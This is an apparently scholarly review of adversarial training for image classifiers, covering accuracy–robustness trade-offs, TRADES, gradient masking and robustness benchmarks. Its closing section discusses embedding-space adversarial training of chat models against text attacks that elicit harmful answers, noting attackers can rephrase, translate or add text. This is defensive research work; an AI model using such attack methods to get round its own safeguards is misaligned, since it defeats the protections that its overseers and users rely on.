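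Theory also supports early stopping. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, study regression with extremely wide networks, whose training behaves like kernel regression. Ordinary training with early stopping reduces adversarial risk at the best rate that any method can guarantee as data accumulate, but training until the network fits noisy targets exactly makes the adversarial risk diverge. Adversarial training also needs early stopping. Hou and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Fu and Wang that prolonged adversarial training eventually reduces robustness in such networks. They also analyze a kernel method with sharp spikes at the training points. Its clean error goes to zero as data accumulate, but its adversarial risk is infinite after a finite training time.

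## Adversarial training as a change of loss or data distribution

Regularization in the textbook sense helps a model do well on new, unaltered inputs when training data are limited. On a rival view, adversarial training instead changes the goal to doing well on inputs that an adversary has altered. The model that does best on altered inputs can do poorly on unaltered ones, even with unlimited training data.

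### A two-point example

Suppose that with probability 0.4 the input is x = −0.1 and the label is −1, and with probability 0.6 the input is x = 0.1 and the label is +1. The adversary may move an input by up to ε = 0.2.

A classifier that predicts the sign of x makes no errors on clean inputs, but the adversary can move each point onto the other, so the classifier's adversarial error is 1. No classifier can be correct on both points under attack, because the adversary can move both to x = 0, where any prediction is wrong for one of them. The best robust classifier therefore predicts the more common label, +1, at both points and errs on 40% of inputs, with or without an attack. Increasing the training set from a thousand examples to a million would not change this classifier.

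The logistic loss gives a similar result. The adversarial loss is lowest for a constant score of 0.405, which corresponds to a 60% probability of +1. This is the best prediction one can make without seeing the input.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example in which the labels alternate in stripes of width ε. The classifier that follows the stripes has a clean error of 0 and an adversarial error of 1, while a constant classifier has a clean error and an adversarial error of one half.

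### Fixed penalties also move the optimum

These examples don't prove that adversarial training is not regularization, because weight decay can have the same effect. If we fit a logistic regression wx + b to the two-point distribution with a penalty of (λ/2)w² and no penalty on b, then for λ above about 0.0115 the model predicts +1 at both points. It misclassifies 40% of clean inputs, however many examples it has seen.

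The two descriptions are also compatible, because adversarial training solves a different problem here, one that differs from standard training by an added penalty. Bungert and colleagues proved that, for the 0–1 loss, the adversarial error equals the clean error plus a perimeter penalty. The sign classifier has a clean error of 0 and a penalty of 1, while the constant classifier has a clean error of 0.4 and a penalty of 0.

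Adversarial training differs more clearly from ordinary regularization in how people choose its strength. In ordinary regularization, the penalty weight λ matters only through its effect on test performance, so someone who saw a 40% error on held-out data would lower λ to reduce the error. The best λ usually shrinks as data accumulate, because chance patterns become less of a problem. In adversarial training, the budget ε depends on the attacker, so neither a high clean error nor more training images is a reason to lower it.

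*Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (Peng and Yang, 2025) shows how the size of an attack and a regularization parameter can combine in one method. The method estimates a function at each point from the training examples within some distance, called the bandwidth. A wider bandwidth averages out more noise but blurs the function, so the bandwidth acts as a regularization parameter. If an adversary can move test inputs by up to r, the method reaches the best possible rate of error with a bandwidth proportional to the larger of r and the bandwidth that would ordinarily be chosen.

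For functions of one variable with limited slope, the usual bandwidth for n examples is n^(−1/3), ignoring constants. That is 0.1 for 1,000 examples and 0.01 for a million. With an attack of size r = 0.05, the bandwidth stops shrinking at about 8,000 examples. The squared error behaves like r² + n^(−2/3), and no method can remove the r² term, because the function may change between the original input and the altered one. Peng and Yang also cite a result for linear regression in which ridge regression is optimal under attack, with a penalty that depends on the attack's size. An ordinary regularizer can therefore solve the adversarial problem if its strength is chosen to suit the attack.

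The contrast is therefore between the original problem and the new one, not between penalties and attacks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues based the coefficient of their gradient penalty on a perturbation budget of 4/255, so their penalty addressed the new problem. Statisticians who work with Wasserstein robustness use an adversary for the original problem.

### Budgets too small to cause a conflict

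In the two-point example, the conflict disappears when ε is below 0.1. The sign classifier then has no adversarial error, because the adversary cannot move either point to the boundary at 0. Classifiers that switch at 0.08 or −0.08 also have no clean error, but an adversary with a budget of 0.05 can fool each of them at one of the points. In this case, adversarial training only selects among classifiers that are already optimal on clean inputs, which is what people usually want from a regularizer.

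*Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* shows how this selection works as the budget shrinks to zero. Under certain conditions, the classifiers that adversarial training finds converge to one with the smallest perimeter among those with the lowest possible clean error. If the data densities are continuous, the perimeter weights each stretch of boundary by the total density there, which favors short boundaries through sparse regions. The theorem assumes some data everywhere in the domain, so it does not cover the two-point example. Lunk and colleagues prove a similar theorem for two-layer networks.

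Sometimes there is essentially only one optimal classifier, so there is nothing to select. *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2024) notes that this is true if the two classes' densities, weighted by how common each class is, vary smoothly and cross at a nonzero rate.

### Accurate features that an adversary can reverse

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a more realistic model of the conflict. Labels are +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of d weak features is drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is small.

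With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is nearly useless. But the average of all of them has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An ℓ∞ adversary with a budget of 2η = 0.06 can move every weak feature's mean from η to −η, which makes the sign of the average wrong 99.9% of the time. It barely affects the strong feature, whose two values differ by 2.

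Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ against this adversary. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 19% when clean accuracy is 99%, and at most 76% when clean accuracy is 96%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean and robust accuracy.

The number 19 comes from inputs whose strong feature points to +1 and whose weak features point to −1. Among clean inputs, these are the 5% of −1 examples whose strong feature is misleading, and under attack they are the 95% of +1 examples whose strong feature is correct. The classifier cannot tell the two cases apart, so predicting +1 gains 19 times as much robust accuracy as it loses in clean accuracy. As in the two-point example, more data would not help, but in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, enough data makes a classifier both accurate and robust.

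For a linear classifier with the hinge loss, adversarial training removes the weak features through the dual norm. A weak feature with weight wᵢ adds η|wᵢ| to the margin on average, while the adversary subtracts 2η|wᵢ|, so the best weight is zero. Tsipras and colleagues used weight decay in both ordinary and adversarial training, and it did not remove the weak features. Weight decay actually favors using them, because spreading weight over many inputs keeps the sum of squares small.

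They also used standard training on a linear classifier that told handwritten 5s from 7s using only the pixels most strongly correlated with the label. It was more robust than an adversarially trained one.

### Whether real images have this conflict

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that common image datasets do not force a choice between accuracy and robustness. They measured the ℓ∞ distance between each image and the nearest one with a different label. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the smallest such distance was 0.212, nearly seven times the usual budget of 0.031, whereas the distance in the two-point example equals the budget. Relative to the budget, street-view house numbers (SVHN) had the smallest distance of the datasets, which was 0.094 after they removed three duplicate or very noisy images.

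If classes are separated like this, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class makes no errors and stays correct under any perturbation smaller than half the gap. Yang and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy comes from current training methods, which generalize poorly. In support, they report that adding dropout to robust training methods, including TRADES, improved clean and robust test accuracy.

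The proof is sound, but it requires knowing every input that could belong to each class. Gaps between the images in a dataset are weak evidence of which inputs those are. If we draw a million examples from the model of Tsipras and colleagues with 10,000 weak features, any two almost certainly differ by more than 3 in some feature, which is 50 times the attack budget of 0.06. The classes are well separated by this measure, yet no classifier can be both 99% accurate on clean inputs and more than 19% accurate under attack.

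Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not guarantee a perfect classifier for the whole distribution. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) adds that an image can be far from every other class but even farther from the rest of its own, so that the nearest training image has the wrong label. The question remains open, and *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) still describes accuracy and robustness as conflicting, because a model can improve its accuracy on one distribution by using correlations that break when conditions change.

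### TRADES and the price of stability

If accuracy and robustness do conflict, it helps to be able to choose how much of one to give up for the other. Zhang and colleagues designed TRADES for this purpose. They start by splitting the adversarial error into the clean error and a *boundary error*, which is the perimeter penalty under another name. The 0–1 loss is hard to optimize, so they replace both parts with smoother losses:

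$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The added term in TRADES measures the stability of the network's prediction, not its correctness, so it needs no label. TRADES can therefore use unlabelled images, and the term counts as regularization by the test of Kukačka and colleagues. Computing the term still requires an attack, which has to start from a small random perturbation because the term is at its minimum when δ = 0 and its gradient there is zero.

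The weight β can change which classifier is best. If β multiplies the boundary error in the two-point example, the sign classifier has a total of β and the constant classifier has a total of 0.4. The constant classifier has the lower total when β is above 0.4, which includes β = 1, the weight that gives the ordinary adversarial error.

On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network with a budget of 0.031 and several values of β.

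| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As β grows, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.4 increases robust accuracy by 15 points and lowers clean accuracy by 3.4, while raising it from 1 to 5 increases robust accuracy by 6 points and lowers clean accuracy by 5.3. On MNIST, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. β looks like an ordinary penalty weight, but a single test score can't determine its value, because choosing it requires deciding how much clean accuracy to give up for a point of robust accuracy.

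### Changing what counts as an attack

Suggala and colleagues argue that the conflict comes from a flawed definition of adversarial risk. The usual definition assumes that every input within the perturbation budget has the same true label as the original. If a perturbation turns a 3 into something people read as an 8, a classifier that answers "8" still incurs a loss.

Their revised definition uses a reference classifier, such as a human. A perturbation counts as adversarial only if three conditions hold:

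- The model agrees with the reference on the original input.
- The reference gives the altered input the same label as the original.
- The model gives the altered input a different label.

Suppose the reference in the two-point example switches from −1 to +1 at x = 0. Moving 0.1 to −0.1 then changes the true label, so that move no longer counts. The sign classifier has zero clean error and zero revised adversarial risk, and the conflict disappears. A classifier that switches at 0.05 also has zero clean error, but the adversary can move 0.1 to 0.03, where the classifier outputs −1 and the true label is still +1, so its revised adversarial risk is 0.6.

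Suggala and colleagues prove this in general. If the reference has the lowest possible clean error, then minimizing the clean risk plus any multiple of the revised adversarial risk gives a classifier that also has the lowest possible clean error. Under the usual definition of adversarial risk, they also need some optimal classifier to keep its prediction constant within ε of almost every input. Without that condition, a large enough weight on the adversarial term lowers clean accuracy, as weights above 0.4 do in the two-point example.

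How much this resolves depends on the reference classifier. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the most accurate classifier relies on the weak features and changes its prediction when the adversary shifts them. If that classifier is the reference, the shift changes the true label, so it is not an attack. A person who noticed only the strong feature would see no change in the label and call the shift an attack. But that person is only 95% accurate, so the theorem does not apply, and Suggala and colleagues acknowledge that a trade-off then returns. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that humans may be in this position on some benchmarks, where models do better by using features that people ignore.

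The revised risk is also hard to train on, because training requires knowing where the reference's label changes. Suggala and colleagues leave this problem to future work and suggest using another trained model in place of the reference.

Suggala and colleagues do not conclude that ordinary training is enough. If the data vary in only a few of many input dimensions and are zero in the rest, the weights on the unused dimensions never receive a gradient and keep their random starting values. These weights have no effect on clean inputs, but an adversary can exploit all of them at once. For a linear model of this kind, they prove that gradient descent can reach optimal clean accuracy while the adversarial risk is at least 95%. Adversarial training is then useful for choosing among equally accurate classifiers.

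### How it differs from data augmentation

Adversarial training can also be seen as data augmentation with the most confusing examples available. Adversarial examples depend on the network, so the training algorithm has to keep making new ones as the network changes, whereas ordinary augmentation can shift or flip all its photographs before training starts. For example, the ordinary MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM examples made for it, but only 40.9% of those made for an adversarially trained network.

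In the two-point example, a fixed set of adversarial examples would be useless. An attack on the sign classifier moves each point onto the other while keeping its label. A classifier trained on the moved points learns to give the wrong answer at both original points. The adversary then need not move anything, and training on the unmoved points brings back the sign classifier. Only training on both the moved and unmoved points leads to the constant classifier.

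Goodfellow and colleagues compare adversarial training to asking for labels on new points and getting labels copied from nearby points. The copied labels are usually right when the perturbation budget is small, but in the example above every moved point gets the wrong label.

Very good data augmentation should raise clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training did so when training examples were few, especially on MNIST. With the full CIFAR-10 training set and a budget of 8/255, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 92.20% to 79.57%. Making half of each batch clean raised clean accuracy only to 84.72% and lowered robust accuracy from 41.93% to 37.56%. This pattern fits the view that adversarial training solves a different problem, but it does not rule out regularization, because a penalty of fixed strength can also help with little data and hurt with a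 lot.

### The random-noise control

Adversarial training also adds variety to the training images. To test whether this variety alone makes networks robust, Goodfellow and colleagues trained MNIST networks on images with random perturbations, which had the same limit of 0.25 per pixel as the adversarial ones.

| Training perturbation | Error on FGSM examples |
|---|---|
| None | 89.4% |
| Randomly +0.25 or −0.25 at each pixel | 86.2% |
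| Uniform noise between −0.25 and 0.25 | 90.4% |
| FGSM | 17.9% |

Training with random noise made almost no difference, although noise of exactly ±0.25 changes every pixel as much as FGSM does. In a linear function of 784 pixels with weights of equal size, the worst perturbation moves the output 28 times as far as a typical random one, so random noise rarely produces a difficult example. FGSM is a weak attack, so 17.9% probably understates the adversarially trained network's worst-case error, but a stronger attack would not lower the error of the noise-trained networks.

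Zhang and colleagues report a similar result on CIFAR-10 for an earlier method that penalized changes in the prediction under Gaussian noise. That method had 0.15% accuracy under PGD, compared with 56.61% for TRADES. The important difference is that TRADES searches for the worst point.

### Adversarial examples as a way to raise clean accuracy

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, used adversarial training to improve performance on the original problem. They suspected that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy because clean and adversarial images have different statistics inside the network. Batch normalization rescales each layer's features using their mean and variance over a batch of images, so a batch containing both kinds of image gives a mean and variance that suit neither.

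Their method, AdvProp, keeps two sets of normalization layers and shares all the other weights. Each update has three steps:

1. Attack the clean images using the network with its adversarial normalization layers.
2. Compute the loss on the clean images with the main layers and on the adversarial images with the adversarial ones.
3. Update the weights to lower the sum of the two losses.

After training, they discard the adversarial normalization layers. Using a perturbation budget of 4 on the 0–255 scale, they compared AdvProp on ImageNet with ordinary training and with training on the same mixture of images without separate normalization layers.

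| Network | Ordinary clean accuracy | Change with shared normalization | Change with AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | −3.2 points | +0.4 points |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | −2.0 points | +0.8 points |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | −1.4 points | +0.8 points |

AdvProp raised the clean accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a larger and more accurate network, from 84.5% to 85.2%. Using the adversarial normalization layers at test time instead of the main ones, with all other weights the same, lowered accuracy to 83.3%. But the same network reached 85.1% with shared normalization, so separate statistics are not always necessary. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the network's size and the small perturbation budget.

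They also treated the budget ε like a penalty weight, choosing it for each EfficientNet by clean accuracy. The smallest EfficientNet did best with a budget of 1 and EfficientNet-B7 with a larger one. They chose the budgets on the same validation images that they used to report the EfficientNet results, which may slightly inflate the gains, but the ResNet comparison used one budget throughout. The gains were larger on blurred, noisy and stylized photographs than on clean images, though they were not trying to make the networks resist attacks.

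The extra accuracy takes a lot of computation. *Fast AdvProp* (2022), which proposes a version that needs less, reports that AdvProp's accuracy dropped to 66.8% when its training was shortened to use the same amount of computation as ordinary training. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021) extends the approach to locating objects in images.

AdvProp is regularization in the textbook sense because it is designed to lower error on new, unaltered images, and it does. It uses the same PGD attack as a defense, but its perturbation budget is only a setting to tune, and an attacker can exceed it.

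## Choosing defenses and interpreting robustness gains

The perturbation budget of a defense has to come from a threat model, which describes what an attacker knows and can change. Clean validation accuracy doesn't show what the budget should be. The usual ℓ∞ budgets, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, are conventions that make results comparable. A real attacker may be able to make larger changes, or changes that no norm describes well.

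### When robustness is worth its cost

How often attacks happen also matters, because robust networks are usually less accurate on clean inputs. Suppose that a fraction p of the inputs to the Swin-B networks of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues has the worst perturbation of up to 4/255, and that all errors are equally bad. The ordinary network is right on 84.19% of clean images and no attacked ones. The adversarially trained network is right on 77.20% of clean images and 56.12% of attacked ones, so it makes fewer errors overall when p is above 11%. If an error on an attacked input is ten times as bad as any other error, the threshold drops to 1.2%.

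The network with the gradient penalty makes the fewest errors of the three only when p is between 11.05% and 11.33%. So the reason to use the penalty is that it saves computation.

Such a calculation needs the accuracy of the same architecture after ordinary training, which papers on robust networks rarely report, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). Bunzel looked for this figure for 186 published robust networks and found it for exactly the same architecture in 90 cases. Those 90 networks are on average less accurate than their ordinary counterparts by 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, 4.0 points on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. The true loss of accuracy may be larger, because many of the robust CIFAR networks had extra training images that the ordinary ones lacked.

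### When a penalty can replace adversarial training

Weight decay is worth tuning alongside adversarial training. Galloway and colleagues consider it the better method overall because it protects against a wider range of perturbations. In their ℓ∞ test on handwritten digits, however, adversarial training gave more protection at about the same clean error. An input-gradient penalty is a reasonable substitute for adversarial training when saving computation matters more than a few points of robust accuracy. The best evidence for it is on ImageNet with ℓ∞ budgets up to 4/255, in networks that have smooth activation functions, start from pretrained weights and are trained with an adaptive optimizer. If adversarial training with three PGD steps takes a week, using the penalty instead saves about two and a half days.

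A larger network does not seem to close the remaining gap. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), a public set of leaderboards for robust image classifiers, lists penalized networks of two sizes. The smaller, Swin-B, has 51.56% robust accuracy, compared with 56.16% for an adversarially trained Swin-B. The larger, Swin-L, has 53.82%, compared with 59.56% for its adversarially trained counterpart, so the gap is slightly wider.

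For ReLU networks, penalizing the change in loss over a finite step is safer than penalizing the exact gradient. The evidence is weaker for ℓ2 budgets. Finlay and Oberman report that an ℓ2 penalty outperformed adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The smallest perturbation that fooled the network had an average ℓ2 length of 0.81 with the penalty and 0.74 with adversarial training. But their adversarial training used an ℓ∞ adversary, so only the penalty targeted the norm used in the test. The penalized network also had a higher clean error, 20.3% compared with 16.3%.

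Because adversarial training does not control its own overfitting, anyone who uses it should set aside images for early stopping.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a network appears robust because gradient-based attacks fail to find adversarial examples that exist. Penalties that favor small gradients are especially suspect, since a network can have small gradients without being robust.

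Shrinking all the logits is one way to reduce the gradient without making the network more robust. Finlay and Oberman prove that the smallest successful perturbation is at least as long as the correct class's lead over the other classes, divided by the steepest slope of that lead. If the lead is 5 and the slope is 10, the attacker must move the input by at least 0.5. Dividing every logit by 10 reduces the lead to 0.5 and the slope to 1, so the guaranteed distance is still 0.5, and the same perturbations still fool the network.

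Enlarging the logits can hide adversarial examples too. For two classes and a margin of 2, the cross-entropy changes at a rate of 0.12 per unit of margin. If all the logits are ten times larger, the margin is 20 and the rate is about two billionths, which computers may round to zero. An attack that follows the loss gradient then has no direction to follow, although the decision boundary has not moved. Finlay and Oberman describe both kinds of rescaling in defensive distillation, an early defense.

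Masking can also come from the shape of the function, as in the clipped network that is flat at the data and steep nearby. Adversarial training can also cause masking if the training attack is weak. Galloway and colleagues recount a finding that adversarial training on ImageNet often produced networks for which the attack generated only easy examples. Such a network does well on its training objective without being robust to better attacks.

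In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically unstable. Attacks designed to work around these gradients defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. According to Galloway and colleagues, adversarial training was the only approach that still showed a significant improvement in robustness after this investigation and another that year.

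Logit pairing failed in a similar way. Adversarial logit pairing penalizes the difference between a network's logits for an image and for its adversarial version. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, reduced the accuracy of an ImageNet network trained this way to 0.6% under the kind of attack it was meant to resist. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach and colleagues, 2018) tested two related penalties that need no adversarial examples. The penalties made the attacker's search harder but gave no real robustness. Adversarial logit pairing did give some robustness, though much less than its inventors had reported.

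Not every penalty fails under strong attacks. RobustBench lists these three on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Penalty | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Makes input gradients resemble natural images | 93.79% | 0.26% |
| Curvature penalty of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | 83.11% | 38.50% |
| Penalizes departures from linearity around each image | 86.28% | 52.84% |

The last two methods evaluate the network at shifted inputs as well as at the original image, so they are less likely to miss steep regions nearby. The architectures differ, so the table can't be used to rank the penalties.

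### What AutoAttack adds

A researcher who tests a new defense with PGD has to choose the step size, the number of steps and the loss to maximize. Poor choices make the defense look more robust than it is. AutoAttack removes most of this freedom by running four attacks with standard settings.

A small demonstration by Croce and colleagues shows how combining attacks helps. They used an adversarially trained network that correctly classified 46 of 50 CIFAR-10 images before any attack and 29 under ordinary PGD. They then ran two of AutoAttack's four attacks in sequence. The first fooled the network on 19 of the 46 images, and the second fooled it on one of the remaining 27, which left 26 correct.

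RobustBench also requires defenses to have gradients that are generally nonzero, make predictions without randomness, and avoid solving an optimization problem for each input. Defenses that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the network much more robust.

AutoAttack can still overstate robustness because, unlike an adaptive attack, it is not designed for a particular defense. MeanSparse, a method from 2024, modifies a trained network by adding an operation to remove small deviations of its internal features from their averages. The operation is flat where it removes a deviation, so its gradient there is zero. RobustBench therefore reports both the AutoAttack result and the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved.

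| Benchmark | MeanSparse, AutoAttack | MeanSparse, best known attack | Best other network, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 87.28% | 84.33% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 58.92% | 59.68% |

Bunzel ranks networks by their robustness under AutoAttack, which puts MeanSparse first on all four benchmarks, but it isn't first on any of them under the best known attacks. On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, MeanSparse adds its operation to the network with 73.71% robust accuracy. The operation seems to add 1.6 points of robustness under AutoAttack, but it lowers robustness by 0.6 points under the adaptive attack.

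### Controls for a reported gain

An accurate attack measures how robust a network is, but it does not show why. Before crediting a gain to the adversarial objective, one would want a comparison that meets six conditions:

1. It includes a penalty baseline with a well-chosen strength, in an architecture where the penalty trains properly. A ReLU network that fails to train with one penalty strength is a poor baseline.
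2. It compares networks with the same clean accuracy. Many methods can gain robust accuracy by giving up clean accuracy, as TRADES does when β increases, so the best comparison is between whole trade-off curves.
3. Every method gets the same data and computation. This includes pretraining, synthetic images and the runs spent on tuning.
4. Every method uses early stopping, based on held-out images and not on the test set. Otherwise the comparison may only show which method overfits more slowly.
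5. The attacks cover several budgets. Small ones show where a first-order penalty is good enough, and a very large one should reduce accuracy to zero. If it does not, the attack is failing.
6. The tests include norms and image changes that training did not use.

The last condition can reverse a ranking. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while the three networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks classified 22.0% to 38.8% correctly. (Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of image corruption.) Galloway and colleagues cite similar failures on MNIST, where adding a constant to every pixel, rotating the digits by 20 degrees or flipping five pixels could defeat a PGD-trained network.

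How to weigh such results depends on the purpose. Galloway and colleagues note that a system is only as secure as its performance against the worst attack, but someone concerned with general reliability might prefer the network that performs best on average across many kinds of change.

### A worked example

Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 results show how much these controls can change a conclusion. Against attacks of size 8/255, the network they adversarially trained for that attack size had 54.0% accuracy and their best penalized network had 41.3%, an apparent advantage of 12.7 points for the adversarial objective.

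However, the adversarially trained network has a clean accuracy of 83.7%, and the penalized one has 91.0%. A second adversarially trained network, with a training budget of 2/255, has 93.8% clean accuracy and 46.1% accuracy at 8/255. Linear interpolation between the two adversarially trained networks gives a robust accuracy of about 48.3% at 91.0% clean accuracy. (Choosing between them at random for each image, after the attacker has committed to a perturbation, would do at least this well on average.) The advantage at equal clean accuracy is therefore about 7 points.

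The adversarially trained networks also took longer to train, at 11 to 12 hours compared with about 5 for the penalized one. Finlay and Oberman also tried "free" adversarial training, which reuses each gradient computation to update both the weights and the perturbation. It took two hours and gave one network with 93.2% clean and 36.1% robust accuracy, and another with 80.1% and 38.5%. At equal clean accuracy, the penalized network is about 5 points more robust than these, but it took two and a half times as long to train. The experiment does not show which method would do better if each had five hours.

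The attacks used 1,000 images, so each robust accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap of 7 points, though differences between training runs could add to the uncertainty. The networks used ReLUs, and the tests did not include AutoAttack. These results suggest that adversarial training was more robust than this penalty in this architecture, but its advantage was roughly half that in the headline comparison, and it took twice as long to train.

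### What the leading networks have in common

In April 2026, the leading network on the RobustBench list for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. The network, a WideResNet-94-16 (the numbers give its depth and width), trained with 300 million synthetic images from a generative model, while CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Bunzel notes that the newest networks on the leaderboards date from 2024.

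The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues has 44.04% robust accuracy on the same list. A few pairs of networks on the list help to separate the causes of the 30-point improvement.

| What changes | What stays the same | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training images | WideResNet-70-16 | 57.14% → 65.87% |
| ResNet-18 to WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million synthetic images | 58.50% → 66.10% |
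| WideResNet-82-8 to WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic images | 71.59% → 73.71% |
| Better synthetic images, though only a fifth as many | WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38% → 67.31% |
| A redesigned loss | WideResNet-28-10, 20 million synthetic images | 67.31% → 67.73% |

The first three rows each compare networks from a single paper, so their training methods should be similar. The last two compare networks from different papers, so other details may differ too. The gains also overlap, so one cannot add them up. But in these pairs, more data or a much larger network adds 7 to 9 points, while the new loss adds less than half a point.

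Without extra data, changes to the objective seem to matter more, but by less than a direct comparison of accuracies suggests. TRADES has 53.08% robust accuracy, 9 points more than the network of Mądry and colleagues with the same architecture. But Rice and colleagues reached 53.42% with the ordinary adversarial objective and early stopping, in a network twice as wide, so most of the 9 points probably did not require a new objective. Adversarial weight perturbation adds another regularizer to adversarial training by also training against small worst-case changes to the weights. This raises robust accuracy to 56.17% with the same architecture as TRADES, a gain of about 3 points.

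The adversarial objective still matters. An ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10 has 94.78% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy. The leading networks all start from some form of adversarial training and differ mainly in how much data and computation they add. A new method may therefore rank first on the leaderboard simply because it used more of both.

### Language models

Words are discrete, so text has no equivalent of a slight change to a pixel. Researchers can instead perturb a language model's embeddings, the vectors that represent words or pieces of words inside the model. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) did this in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* and proposed it only as regularization. The perturbed vectors do not correspond to actual words, so an attacker who can only type text cannot enter them.

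More recently, Xhonneux and colleagues (2024) used the same idea as a defense. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, they trained chat models against perturbed embeddings, which takes far less computation than searching over possible texts. The models became substantially more resistant to attacks that use text to elicit harmful answers.

The perturbation budget does not explain this success. If the nearest other word is at a distance of 1 and the budget is 0.1, the set of allowed perturbations contains no text except the original. A real attacker can rephrase a request, translate it or add several paragraphs. Robustness within the budget therefore does not guarantee robustness to such changes, and testing with text attacks is the only way to find out whether the protection carries over. The budget is a setting to tune, as it is in AdvProp, but here it should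 be chosen by measuring both resistance to realistic text attacks and performance on ordinary requests.
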